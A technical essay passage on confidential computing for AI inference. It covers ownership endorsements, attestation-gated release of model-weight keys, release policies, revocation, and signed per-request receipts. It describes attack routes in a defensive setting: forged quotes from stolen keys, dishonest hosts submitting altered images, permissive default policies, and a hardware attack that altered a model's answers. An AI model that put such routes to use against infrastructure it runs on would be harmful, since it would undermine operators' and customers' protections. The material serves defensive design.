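Intel has a simpler scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), for identifying the owner of a processor. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes an endorsement as a signed file that contains one Intel platform's identifier and its owner's name, preferably an internet domain such as a cloud provider's. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs the file. Every TDX quote already includes the platform's identifier, and if it matches the one in the file, the verifier adds the owner's name to its result.

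This would help against quotes forged with a stolen key. The identifier also appears in the processor's certificate, so an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can invent the measurements but is still tied to that server's identity. Google or Microsoft would not have endorsed that processor, so a relying party that accepts only endorsed processors from owners it trusts would reject the forged quote.

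The endorsement gives a name, and the relying party has to judge how much to trust it. A small GPU host can truthfully endorse its own servers even if they sit in an unlocked room. Bronk and colleagues don't define who may sign endorsements, so each relying party must decide which signers to trust. If it wants the signer and the owner to be the same, it must also compare them, because the format allows them to differ.

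Endorsements can also remain valid after the facts they certify have changed. The format sets no maximum lifetime, and Intel's tool defaults to five years. There is no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. An owner can reset a machine to factory settings, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless, but a thief or a dishonest operator has no reason to do that. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how a data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building and have it still pass as one in the data centre until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. Bronk and colleagues advise short lifetimes, and a provider could renew endorsements whenever Intel issues security updates that require new certificates.

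The tools are recent. An Intel forum post by Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, announced a first version of the generator that could only extract identifiers. The July 2026 draft describes open-source tools that also build, sign and check endorsements. The essay on TEE networks found no mid-sized hosting provider that endorsed its machines, and no equivalent from AMD. The essay predates the finished tools, so adoption may have grown since.

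### Witnesses and the gap around the GPU

Blockchain projects need a solution for operators who can't or won't sign. After TEE.fail, Secret Network, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint effort, also called Proof of Cloud. At its first level, people verify that a specific provider controls a specific processor. The second level would use DCEA's method, and the third would monitor machines continuously.

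When the essay appeared, only the first level was running. Its public hardware register had no search interface, and checking every processor in person doesn't scale to a large fleet. A witness's report also covers only one visit, so a machine can be moved the next day.

| Scheme | Who vouches | What the verifier learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | Cloud provider, through TPM certificates | The CVM runs on a certified machine; on bare metal, also that the host software is approved | Few providers support it fully |
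| Intel POE | Owner, or a signer acting for it | Who owns the processor | No check of the host software; long-lived endorsements |
| Proof of Cloud, first level | Human witnesses | A provider had control of the processor | In-person checks don't scale |

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider POE sufficient for many conventional clouds, where contracts bind the companies involved. DCEA is more useful where the hardware owner and the hypervisor operator don't trust each other, because POE doesn't cover the hypervisor. The two can be used together, with POE identifying the owner and DCEA checking the host software.

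All three schemes attest to the machine that contains the CPU. The GPU's location can only be inferred from the measured software that opened the encrypted session, and that session would keep working through a relay to another building. This may be tolerable for the hospital's privacy, because a relay would have access only to encrypted data. It is a larger problem for anyone who needs to know where the GPU is, such as a customer whose contract restricts processing to one country. That customer would need an inventory of the GPUs in each server, signed by someone who has reason to keep it accurate.

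## How attestation decides which servers receive keys and data

Attestation protects people only when someone outside the server withholds something the server needs until the evidence is good. For inference, this is usually the decryption key for the model's weights, which the model company controls. It can also be the prompt, which a customer such as a hospital controls. Attestation itself doesn't restrict the server, so a GPU host can still connect a machine that fails every check to the internet and accept letters from hospitals.

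In 2026 NVIDIA built a reference architecture around the key. Other companies can copy this design, which names its components and versions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture, AI labs protect their weights by offering models through their own cloud services, while business customers want to process data on machines they control. The architecture lets a lab send the model to those machines in encrypted form. The method also suits machines rented from a GPU host, as in the example of the hospital, the model company and the host.

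### What each party fears

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way trust dilemma in which each party could lose something to the others.

| Who | Fear | What answers it | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | The host's administrators copy the weights | The key goes only to an attested machine | An owner who attacks the memory wires |
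| Model company | Someone uses a different program to decrypt the weights and save them | The key goes only to an approved program | A flaw in the approved program |
| GPU host | A tenant's program attacks the host | Each workload runs in its own virtual machine | The host can't look inside to see what is running |
| Hospital | The host reads the letter | The confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the GPU's confidential computing mode | An owner who attacks the memory wires |
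| Hospital | The model company keeps or leaks the letter | Measurements of the program, if someone has read its code | Anything the approved code does with the letter |

Attestation helps the model company most, because the company decides which servers get the key. It does little for the host, which relies on ordinary isolation between virtual machines.

A released key means that the model company's broker accepted a machine, and the hospital has only the company's word for that. The twelve steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* end when the service starts to accept requests, and none includes a check by the customer. This hardly matters if the hospital runs the servers itself. Otherwise, it should ask for its own attestation evidence and encrypt the letter to a key that exists only inside the CVM.

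Even then, the hospital learns which program will read the letter, but not what the program does with it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design does not protect against logging by the application. For regulated data, it suggests that the parties may still need a source code review, an outside audit or reproducible builds.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

Many services package each program in a container with the files it needs, then use software called Kubernetes to run the containers across servers in groups called pods. The pods on a server normally share its operating system kernel, so whoever controls the server can read them. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, uses another project called Kata Containers to give each pod its own small CVM. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the first generally available version of NVIDIA's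 set-up came out in May 2026.

The key broker in this set-up is called Trustee. NVIDIA's *Attestation* divides it into three services: one communicates with the servers and releases keys, one checks the servers' evidence, and one stores the reference values. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* assigns the model company to run these services or choose who does. If the GPU host ran them, it would be approving its own machines.

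A deployment goes like this:

1. The model company signs a container image with the serving program, encrypts the weights, and writes the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The host and the supplier of the confidential computing software register reference values for the guest operating system, the container image, the policy inside the CVM and the state of the GPU.
3. The host prepares its servers and puts the GPUs in confidential computing mode. Kubernetes chooses a server for the pod.
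4. Kata starts a CVM for the pod, and the CPU measures it.
5. Software in the CVM asks the broker for the key. It receives a nonce and collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the guest and the workload.
6. Trustee checks the evidence against the reference values, with NVIDIA's remote service checking the GPU's part.
7. If the result satisfies the policy, the broker sends the key into the CVM over an encrypted channel.
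8. The serving program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

The host stores the encrypted weights but never has the key. Software inside the CVM downloads and unpacks the container image, so the host can't inspect the serving program either.

Step 2 lets the host, which is not trusted, help write the reference values. The host knows its hardware best, but a dishonest host could submit the hash of a guest image it had altered. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the guest image's hash to be on file before any production key is released. The model company should confirm where that hash came from, ideally by rebuilding the image.

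The CPU also measures the CVM before the container arrives, so the launch measurement alone doesn't identify the program. The problem is worse for Confidential AI, the company behind the Blackwell benchmarks by Asad and Grunseid, because its system puts a whole Kubernetes server inside one CVM. The company's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two pods on such a server have the same attestation even if they run different programs. If the broker had relied on launch measurements alone, any pod could have fetched another pod's secrets. The company couldn't rely on Kubernetes to identify the pods, because the party the company distrusts controls Kubernetes.

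Confidential Containers uses an agent policy to restrict what the container software inside the CVM may do. The host supplies the policy's rules at boot in a field called init-data, and the CPU's signed evidence includes a hash of that field. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the broker can check the hash before it releases a secret. If the host loosened the rules, the hash would change. The rules stop the host from opening a command line in the running container, which Kubernetes administrators can normally do.

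### A release policy, rule by rule

Confidential Containers warns that Trustee's default release policy accepts any request with evidence from a real TEE and guarantees nothing about the state of that TEE. A dishonest host could therefore start a CVM containing its own program, ask for the model key and print it. NVIDIA's documentation describes the same default as denying clients without valid TEE evidence, which is accurate but makes it sound stricter than it is. Intel tells Trust Authority customers to write their own policy because the service's default policy doesn't evaluate whether the machine is trustworthy.

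The example policies for Trustee are stricter, but the ones that evaluate evidence check only the CPU's part of the token, so a model company that copied one would release its key without any condition on the GPU. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, Red Hat's version of Trustee gives the operator three files, which are a policy for CPU evidence, a policy for GPU evidence, and a resource policy for access to the secrets. The resource policy has to require good results from both kinds of evidence.

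Suppose the model company wants to serve its model on single B200 GPUs in servers with Intel CPUs. A reasonable policy might be:

| Rule | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| GPU model | GB100, with the B200 variant in the signed report |
| VBIOS | 97.00.C5.00.xx or later |
| Driver | 580.65.06 or later, with the kernel driver covered by the CVM's measurements |
| GPU checks | Measurements "success", secure boot on, debugging "disabled" |
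| CPU | An approved generation, from an approved owner, with debugging off |
| CVM and workload | Measurements and init-data hash on an exact list |
| Binding | The approved CVM software opened the GPU session and checked the GPU's mode |
| Token age | Five minutes at most, with the broker's own nonce |
| Revoked certificate | No key |
| Verifier unreachable | No new keys; running servers may continue for 24 hours |

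The minimum versions are the ones NVIDIA published for driver 580 in August 2025, so a policy written today could reasonably set higher ones. The two time limits are examples, and each company has to choose its own.

A policy that sets a minimum driver version must split version numbers at the dots and compare each part as a number. NVIDIA's token gives the driver version as a string, and software that compares strings from left to right places 550.127.05 before 550.90.07, because 1 comes before 9. If the minimum were 550.90.07, a broker that compared versions this way would reject 550.127.05, the release that fixed attestation for Hopper GPUs with repaired memory. Measurements are hashes and have no order, so the policy needs a list of exact values instead of a minimum, and someone has to add a value for each update and remove the old ones.

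NVIDIA's list of supported GPUs includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. A model that needs several Hopper GPUs must use Protected PCIe mode, so a policy that requires "on" mode would reject those servers. Every GPU in a server must be in a protected mode. The design doesn't support splitting one GPU among several virtual machines, so a hospital with a small model has to pay for a whole GPU.

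Copying the list of supported CPUs would be a mistake because it includes AMD's third-generation EPYC 7003. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how software alone can extract the secret behind that generation's report-signing keys. The two supported Intel families, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, are both on Intel's list of processors affected by TEE.fail, so the example also requires an approved owner.

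Physical attacks are a problem for the use NVIDIA had in mind, where a hospital runs a company's model in its own server room, because the hospital has physical access to the machines that hold the weights. NVIDIA treats most physical attacks as out of scope and says that hosts should be in physically secure data centres, but this doesn't protect the model company if the hospital itself is dishonest. A hospital with a stolen Intel key could forge an attestation quote and collect the model key without running a confidential virtual machine (CVM) at all. For weights that cost millions to train, the model company also needs a contract and inspections, and may need to turn down customers it doesn't trust.

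The GPU, the CVM and the guest software each have debugging facilities, and the policy has to exclude all of them. NVIDIA's GPU token has a claim called dbgstat that should read "disabled". Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes a claim with the same name that shows whether a machine runs the production version of Google's Confidential Space image, and that one should read "disabled-since-boot". A rule written for one claim would fail on the other.

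A broker that sends its own nonce for each request hardly needs a limit on token age, since the evidence can't be older than the nonce. The limit matters more in the passport model, where many customers rely on the same attestation result. A customer who accepts tokens up to a day old could accept a machine that someone reconfigured after its token was issued.

### Revocations, outages and keys already released

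A host can block the queries that would reveal a revoked certificate, so a broker shouldn't release keys while the verifier is unreachable. The expected behavior in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* is for the workload to "fail closed", so it receives no key during an outage or when a certificate's status is missing.

Because of this caution, if a server restarts while NVIDIA's remote service is down, the model stays offline until the service returns. One remedy is to keep spare servers that already hold the key. Another is to use Intel's local verifier, as long as it can get NVIDIA's manifests and certificate statuses. If the model company relies on stored copies of these, the policy should limit their age, or a revocation may take weeks to take effect. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists this cache, the policy versions and the key identifiers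 among the items a deployment should record.

A broker can refuse to release a key, but it can't take back one it has already released. In NVIDIA's test for a disabled key, the refusal takes effect when the service starts. A server that already has the weights in memory can keep running, so a host can continue using a revoked machine by not restarting it.

To close this gap, the approved software in the CVM can attest again at intervals and erase the weights if the broker refuses it. The host can't remove that behaviour without changing the measurements. However, a broker outage would then affect running servers too, so the software needs a grace period. The 24 hours in the example would keep the service running through an overnight verifier outage, but would also let a revoked machine keep using the weights for up to an extra day.

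The setup needs testing before the real key is added, and NVIDIA suggests using a harmless test key. The tester first requests it from an approved pod, which should receive it. The tester then repeats the request under conditions that should each make it fail: an unapproved image, altered launch settings, a GPU out of confidential computing mode, expired certificates, or the broker switched off. For each attempt, NVIDIA lists the evidence to keep, such as the name of the measurement that caused a refusal.

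Trustee's quick-start exercise also ends in a refusal. It runs on any Linux machine and uses fake evidence, so it shows that the services are running but doesn't test the hardware checks.

### Keys from a broker and keys sealed to a machine

A machine must ask the broker for the key each time it restarts, unless it stores the key itself, encrypted with a second key that only its chip can produce. Storing a key this way is called sealing. CENSUS describes sealing for SGX enclaves on Intel processors, where each chip has a root seal key that the manufacturer neither stores nor exports. Protected programs derive their own keys from it to save data between restarts. CENSUS also lists inconsistent secure storage among the weaknesses it found. Anyone who wants to seal a secret to a whole CVM should first confirm that the platform supports it.

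In Confidential Containers, "sealed secrets" are secrets that Trustee delivers to the CVM after attestation, so despite their name they belong to the broker design.

| | External broker | Key sealed to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at each restart | Broker applies its current policy | None |
| Withdrawing access | Refuse the next request | Needs the machine's cooperation, or new weights under a new key |
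| Broker or network outage | Restarted servers can't load the model | Restarted servers can load it |
| Moving to another server | Attest and request the key again | Deliver the key again from outside |
| Main risk | The broker and its administrators | Old approvals that nobody reviews |

Even with sealing, a broker still has to deliver the key the first time, and should attest the machine before doing so. After that, the machine can open its sealed copy without a new decision from the broker. If researchers break that generation of processor the following month, the model company can't stop the machine from opening its copy. Fetching the key from a broker each time is therefore the better choice for expensive weights on other people's servers, while sealing makes more sense for a site with a poor connection or for data that belongs to the machine's own operator.

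The broker then becomes a target, since it can release the key to anyone. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't cover. Confidential AI runs its broker in a CVM too, so the server's administrators can't access the key. The model company has to verify the broker's attestation before trusting it with the key, and whoever can change the release policy still decides who gets the key.

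The key pair for the hospital's letter needs neither a broker nor long-term storage, because the CVM can create a new one at every start. The private key disappears when the CVM stops, so old letters recorded from the network stay unreadable unless someone copied the key while the CVM was running.

### Services that use attested servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the best-documented large service of this kind, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It began in 2024 on Apple's own chips, and in June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend the service to Google Cloud. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential computing mode, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation.

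Here the thing held back is the user's data. Apple's devices will trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The rest of the design seems to take the attacks of 2025 seriously:

- Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, to which it can add entries but not alter old ones. A forged quote from a processor in someone's garage would come from a machine that isn't in the ledger.
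- For components that could leak user data, software attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would still need to defeat another company's chip.
- A separate CVM holds the attested keys and takes no input from outside. A flaw in the program that reads users' requests therefore doesn't expose the keys directly.
- Apple counts the firmware, the host's operating system and the application among the things it must be able to verify, so it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone.

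Apple also promised to publish all the binaries and give outside researchers access to live machines. These are Apple's own descriptions, and it said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is keeping its own servers running in parallel, and that the companies haven't disclosed capacity, price or regions. It also reports that the certificate company DigiCert is providing attestation independent of Google's verification, which would help customers who don't want to rely on Google to verify itself.

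Other companies have published less detail. A paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs treats protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate requirements. It considers either using an AI chip with its own protected mode or connecting an ordinary chip to a CPU's TEE. The second option would matter for chips that can't sign evidence, although the CPU would then have to attest on the chip's behalf. The paper describes a design and isn't evidence that Anthropic's public services work this way.

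Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a commercial service that aims to keep prompts and answers from the operator of the underlying servers. According to NVIDIA, Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on Blackwell GPUs at customers' own sites, and Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for voice models and recordings. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, so a customer should ask each vendor which checks a server must pass and who can change those checks.

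### What an approved server can still do wrong

An attested server runs the approved program, including its bugs. If the serving program mishandles a specially written prompt and shows one patient's letter to another user, every measurement is still correct. Approving exact versions can prolong the problem, because the repaired version has a new hash and the broker will refuse it until someone updates the approved list. The model company must also remove the old version from the list, or the host could go back to it.

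NVIDIA warns that settings Kubernetes passes to a container can be manipulated unless they arrive as sealed secrets through Trustee. If the serving program reads the address of its log server from such a setting, a dishonest host might substitute its own address and receive whatever the program logs. The same caution applies to storage that the host attaches to the pod.

The host still controls whether the service runs. It can delete the pod, cut the network or decline to start the workload, so a hospital that depends on the summaries needs a second provider or another way to do the work.

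Attestation also does not show whether the model is any good. A genuine B200 with correct firmware can run exactly the weights the model company encrypted and still produce a summary that leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. Testing the model is a separate task, but attestation can show that the model in service is the one that was tested, provided the evidence covers the weights.

Attestation helps more directly against people who interfere with a good model. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated, on an NVIDIA platform, how an attacker who compromises a server's supporting hardware could change a model's answers without the user noticing. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the altered model greatly raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan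 and told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

The attack works only if the attacker has access to particular networking or management hardware in the data centre and certain protections are off. NVIDIA told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections block the attack. In Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) presents the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. Eclypsium sells firmware-checking tools, so it gains from the publicity, but both companies agree that the outcome depends on how the server is configured.

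A remote customer can't see that configuration, which is the strongest practical argument for checking it through attestation before sending a prompt. The GPU's report alone isn't enough, because its measurements cover firmware and settings but not the weights in memory, which an attacker could change without altering any hash. The CVM and the GPU's confidential computing mode protect that memory from other devices, so the policy has to require evidence of both.

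A CPU quote and a GPU report don't cover the firmware of the server's baseboard management controller, which is used for remote management, so that firmware needs a separate check. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in such firmware and wrote nine working exploits. The data centre's operator can check the firmware with the kind of whole-server evidence that Sun and colleagues propose, but the hospital would have to rely on the operator to do so.

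## Recording attestation for each inference request

A server usually attests once, when it starts, and may then answer requests for weeks. NVIDIA points out that attestation therefore adds no delay to individual requests. But the attestation token contains nothing about those requests. A hospital that sends a letter to be summarized on Tuesday needs evidence that connects its request and the summary to the machine that passed the check on Monday.

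### Signing every response

The usual solution is a signing key that exists only inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM). Phala's *Confidential AI API* described a simple version in February 2025, and later designs add hashes and nonces. Put together, the method works like this:

1. At start-up, software in the CVM generates a signing key pair and ties the public key to the CPU quote through the report data field, as it can for the key that encrypts the letter.
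2. The hospital checks the quote and its measurements once, and keeps the public key.
3. For each request, the software signs a short record, or receipt, with a hash of the request, a hash of the response and a digest of the attestation token.
4. The hospital hashes its own copies of the letter and the summary, compares the results with the receipt, and checks the signature.

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format for such receipts. It is an individual Internet-Draft from the company Cyntrisec, and expires in January 2027 unless renewed. On Intel TDX, the draft fills the 64 bytes of report data like this:

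report data = SHA-512(label || platform || protocol version || connection key || signing key || nonce || optional hash of other evidence)

Because the hash includes the connection key, the hospital can confirm that its encrypted connection ends in the same CVM that signs the receipts. The CVM must use the signing key only for receipts, because an attacker might otherwise pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt.

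Step 2 is easy to skip because a receipt with a valid signature looks complete without it. But an attacker with a stolen signing key could put the digest of any healthy machine's attestation in the receipt, and the hospital would notice only by checking that this attestation contains the key.

Cyntrisec's own software shows how hard this is to get right. On TDX, its receipts refer to a quote generated at start-up, while a separate attestation carries the signing key. Tsyrulnikov doesn't accept that arrangement as evidence of a TEE, and reports that the complete check has worked only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The receipt format also leaves out the GPU, so in a February 2026 test on a Google Cloud machine with an H100, the receipt covered only the CPU side.

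Even a complete receipt shows only that a program in an attested CVM signed these two hashes, not that the summary came from the model. A signature without attestation is even weaker evidence. According to Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature*, the EigenAI service signs responses with the operator's key, which identifies the operator but gives no evidence about the hardware.

### A sample record

A record for the hospital's letter could contain the fields below, hashes of the letter and the summary, and the CVM's signature over all of it. The version numbers come from Intel's sample token, and the other values are invented.

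| Field | Example | Who vouches for it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model | GB100 | GPU's certificates, read by NVIDIA's verifier | Names the chip, not the product |
| Device identifier | 48-digit number | GPU's certificates | The GPU may be in another machine |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | GPU, for the firmware only | The kernel driver may be a modified copy |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | GPU | An old version with known flaws can pass |
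| Digest of the measurements | One SHA-256 hash | GPU for the measurements, CVM for the digest | Nobody can compare it with NVIDIA's manifests without the full report |
| Confidential mode | On | GPU's signed report | A careless program may write "on" for devtools |
| Debug status | Disabled | NVIDIA's verifier | Covers the GPU but not the CVM |
| Nonce | 32 random bytes | Whoever sent it | Means little to an auditor who didn't send it |
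| Verifier | Intel and NVIDIA | Signatures on the tokens | One token may contain two verdicts |
| Time | Attested 14:00, answered 14:20 | Verifier's clock, then the CVM's | The CVM's clock may be wrong |
| Token digest | One SHA-256 hash | CVM | The token may be lost, or belong to another machine |
| Model digest | One SHA-256 hash | Program in the CVM | Identifies the files, not the numbers in memory |

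The CVM's signature covers every field, but it proves only that the program wrote them. Tsyrulnikov sorts AIR's 18 fields by how others could check them. Two can be compared with the CPU's attestation, and four with something a customer already has, such as the letter or the nonce. The remaining 12 either require trusting the program or only describe the format.

One of those 12 gives the security mode, either "production" or "evaluation". Tsyrulnikov tells verifiers to reject "evaluation" when they need production security, but not to treat "production" as evidence, since a dishonest program would also write that. The confidential mode in the sample record should not be treated as evidence either, unless the GPU's signed report is there to support it.

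The verifier field should name every service involved. A composite token from Intel also contains NVIDIA's verdict, so a record that names only Intel omits the source of the GPU result.

The confidential virtual machine (CVM) supplies the timestamp for each response. On Nitro, the timestamp comes from the host's clock, which the operator controls. A new nonce in each request assures the client that the receipt is fresh, but an auditor who reads the receipt a year later must rely on the date the program recorded.

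For the model digest, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of API providers that swap models, suggests that the program in the CVM check a hash of the weights. Customers can confirm that it does this only if the program is open source, but the weights can stay private. The record also needs to include how the program computed the digest, because AIR allows a hash of one file, of several files joined in alphabetical order, or of a list of hashes that can include the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. A program could still load the correct files and then reduce the weights to fewer bits, so the hospital also needs the program's measurement.

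### Storing the attestation once

A CPU quote is typically 2 to 8 kilobytes, according to Phala, and a receipt is typically under 1 kilobyte, according to Tsyrulnikov. Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of evidence (the quote, the GPU report, certificates and tokens) takes 30 kilobytes, a receipt takes 1 kilobyte, and a server attests hourly and handles ten requests a second.

| Method | Per request | Per day | Per year |
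|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt with full evidence | 31 KB | 26.8 GB | 9.8 TB |
| Receipt with a digest, evidence stored hourly | 1 KB | 0.86 GB | 0.32 TB |

With the second method, 36,000 requests share each set of evidence, and the 24 daily sets total less than a megabyte. The difference in storage grows with the size of the evidence. NanoGPT's *TEE Verification*, a November 2026 guide from a company that resells model access, reports several megabytes of evidence for a session on Chutes. At 3 megabytes, storing the evidence with every request would take 2.6 terabytes a day.

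A digest is useless unless someone keeps the evidence. NanoGPT found that receipts from one supplier, RedPill, disappeared within a day, and tells customers to save each receipt as soon as the reply ends. The hospital should also download the evidence once for every hour in which it sends letters, along with NVIDIA's manifests and certificate statuses from that day. Otherwise, an auditor could later find that the certificates had expired and have no proof that they were valid at the time.

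### How often to attest again

An example report in Phala's documentation becomes stale after one hour. Whether hourly checks are frequent enough depends on what could change between them.

A new attestation can reveal a revoked certificate, a different GPU, or a changed software-controlled GPU setting. It is less useful against an attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program, because the boot measurements stay the same. Replacing the signing key at every attestation helps in that case, since a stolen key then stops working within the hour. Phala's published keys have an expiry date, and Phala's *Verify Attestation* advises rejecting dates implausibly far in the future.

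In the sample record, the server attested at 14:00 and answered the request at 14:20. If it attests again at 15:00 with the same GPU and measurements, and hasn't restarted in between, the response falls between two matching attestations. That is better evidence than the 14:00 attestation alone, although a setting could still have changed and changed back between the two.

Attesting for every request closes most of the gap but takes time. NEAR AI states that each request to its protected models returns a hardware-signed attestation. In the location tests by Rezabek and colleagues, a TDX attestation took between 0.05 and 1.1 seconds, which is tolerable for one long summary but not for a busy chat service. On Chutes, the evidence covers every machine that serves the model, and NanoGPT warns that fetching it can take about a minute. A hospital that sends its letters in one daily batch could request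 a fresh attestation just before sending them. For other traffic, attesting hourly and after every restart, GPU reset or driver update seems a reasonable compromise.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A provider that keeps the receipts could delete or replace an embarrassing one. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so changing one receipt changes every later hash. The provider could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash.

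Large logs usually arrange the hashes as a tree with a single root hash, as dm-verity does for a disk. An outside service signs the root, and anyone can prove that a receipt is in the log by supplying the hashes between it and the root. In a log of one day's 864,000 receipts, each proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

An outside log also gives an independent timestamp, which the receipt lacks. Tsyrulnikov notes that it shows when the receipt entered the log, not when the model ran, and that a log can't detect a receipt nobody submitted. Numbering the receipts reveals any missing from the middle of a session but not from the end, and the numbers start again when the server restarts. The hospital can protect its own letters by refusing any summary without proof that its receipt is in the log, but it can't tell whether the provider ran other requests without logging them.

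### The privacy cost of permanent identifiers

A GPU's device identifier lasts as long as the GPU. Anyone who collects receipts that contain it can tell which requests ran on the same GPU, estimate how many GPUs a provider owns, and work out which customers share them. A CVM's signing key similarly links all the receipts signed with it.

Intel tried to limit this kind of tracking. According to CENSUS, the processor's provisioning identifier is encrypted before it goes to Intel's certificate service. But the quote comes with a certificate specific to that processor, so publishing the quote identifies the processor.

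Tsyrulnikov avoids the problem by banning hardware identifiers and the hardware model from AIR receipts. That suits an anonymous service but not a customer who is paying for a particular GPU. As a compromise, a provider could put a hash of the identifier combined with a secret value in the receipt, and give the secret only to an auditor. Providers could also use a separate signing key for each customer, but would then have to attest every key.

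The request hash can also reveal the contents of the request. If a program asks a model only yes-or-no questions about a patient, an outsider can hash every possible question and see which one matches. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this, but then nobody can check the hash without the secret.

### Services that already issue receipts

Phala's inference service provides a signed receipt for every response. Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* lists what its gateway records, including hashes of the request and response, the server it chose, and the result of checking that server. The receipt refers to a separate session record, which contains the evidence about the server. The record's name is a hash of its contents, so altering the evidence would change the name.

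The gateway signs the receipt, but another machine may run the model. Phala states that its attestation report describes the gateway, and according to Phala's *Verify Signature*, the evidence about the servers behind the gateway varies by provider. NanoGPT found that for RedPill models on Tinfoil, 0G or NEAR AI, the session listed GPU attestation as "unknown". For NEAR AI, the session covered only that company's gateway. A hospital with a valid receipt for one of these models would have no evidence of which GPU processed its letter.

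Resellers can also make replies harder to verify, because the hashes cover exact bytes. The reseller NanoGPT normally rebuilds replies before passing them on, so they no longer match the receipt. Customers can request an exact copy, but then lose features such as automatic retries.

Other services follow similar schemes. io.net creates its signing key inside the TEE and publishes a hash of the program's container image, according to its *Verification Guide*. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* checks each response against a key in a public registry. Playbooks' *near-ai-cloud*, a copy of NEAR AI's own guide, tells customers to confirm that the CPU quote and the GPU token contain the same nonce, and calls this binding. But a shared nonce doesn't prove that the two chips are in the same machine, as the reused GPU report showed in 2025.

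Independent checks are less reassuring than the documentation. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests providers daily, listed 22 model entries in a snapshot from May 2026. Nine had GPU evidence that verified, and only one passed every check required for its type. Some failures were only timeouts or missing models, so the count understates what the services could prove. Three of the registry's findings are more serious:

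- A customer who asked NEAR AI for DeepSeek-V3.1 got a Qwen model instead. A program caught the switch because it compared the model's name in the evidence with the name in the request.
- The machines behind Phala's models on RedPill ran a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in. The CPU had measured this version correctly, so the quote was valid.
- A verification program from Phala read tokens from Intel and NVIDIA without checking their signatures.

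*AEX* (2026), another proposal for signing API responses, describes the remaining work as engineering and standardisation, such as agreeing how customers find a provider's keys. The registry's findings suggest that providers also need to use the existing checks properly.

### Reproducing an answer

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Attestation partly addresses this, but the customer must then trust the chip maker. An auditor could instead run the request again and compare the results, which requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. The GPU model and software versions can also affect the comparison.

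The order in which a chip adds and rounds numbers can change the result, and NVIDIA's libraries split large sums differently for different chips. The effect depends on the number format, and BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps far fewer digits than the 32-bit FP32. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer.

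Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in 12 configurations covering two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They always took the most probable next token, so in theory the answers should have been identical. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME'24 mathematics test, the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The test has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers have a large effect. On the 500-question MATH500, the BF16 standard deviation was 1.04 points. The design doesn't show how much of the variation came from the GPU type alone.

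Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, isolated the chip. They ran seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with identical software:

| Pair | Multiplications that differed with NVIDIA's library | With fixed addition order |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| A100 and H100 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
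| H100 and L40S | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The differences were at most about five parts in a million, but they affected 88 to 99 per cent of the numbers in each result that differed. The fixed order removed them from the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, but Cooper and colleagues didn't change the attention layers. They also found that one model's template inserted the current date into the prompt. In runs that spanned two days, this alone caused apparent divergence between GPUs in up to 37.6 per cent of prompts. A request hash should therefore cover the final text that reaches the model.

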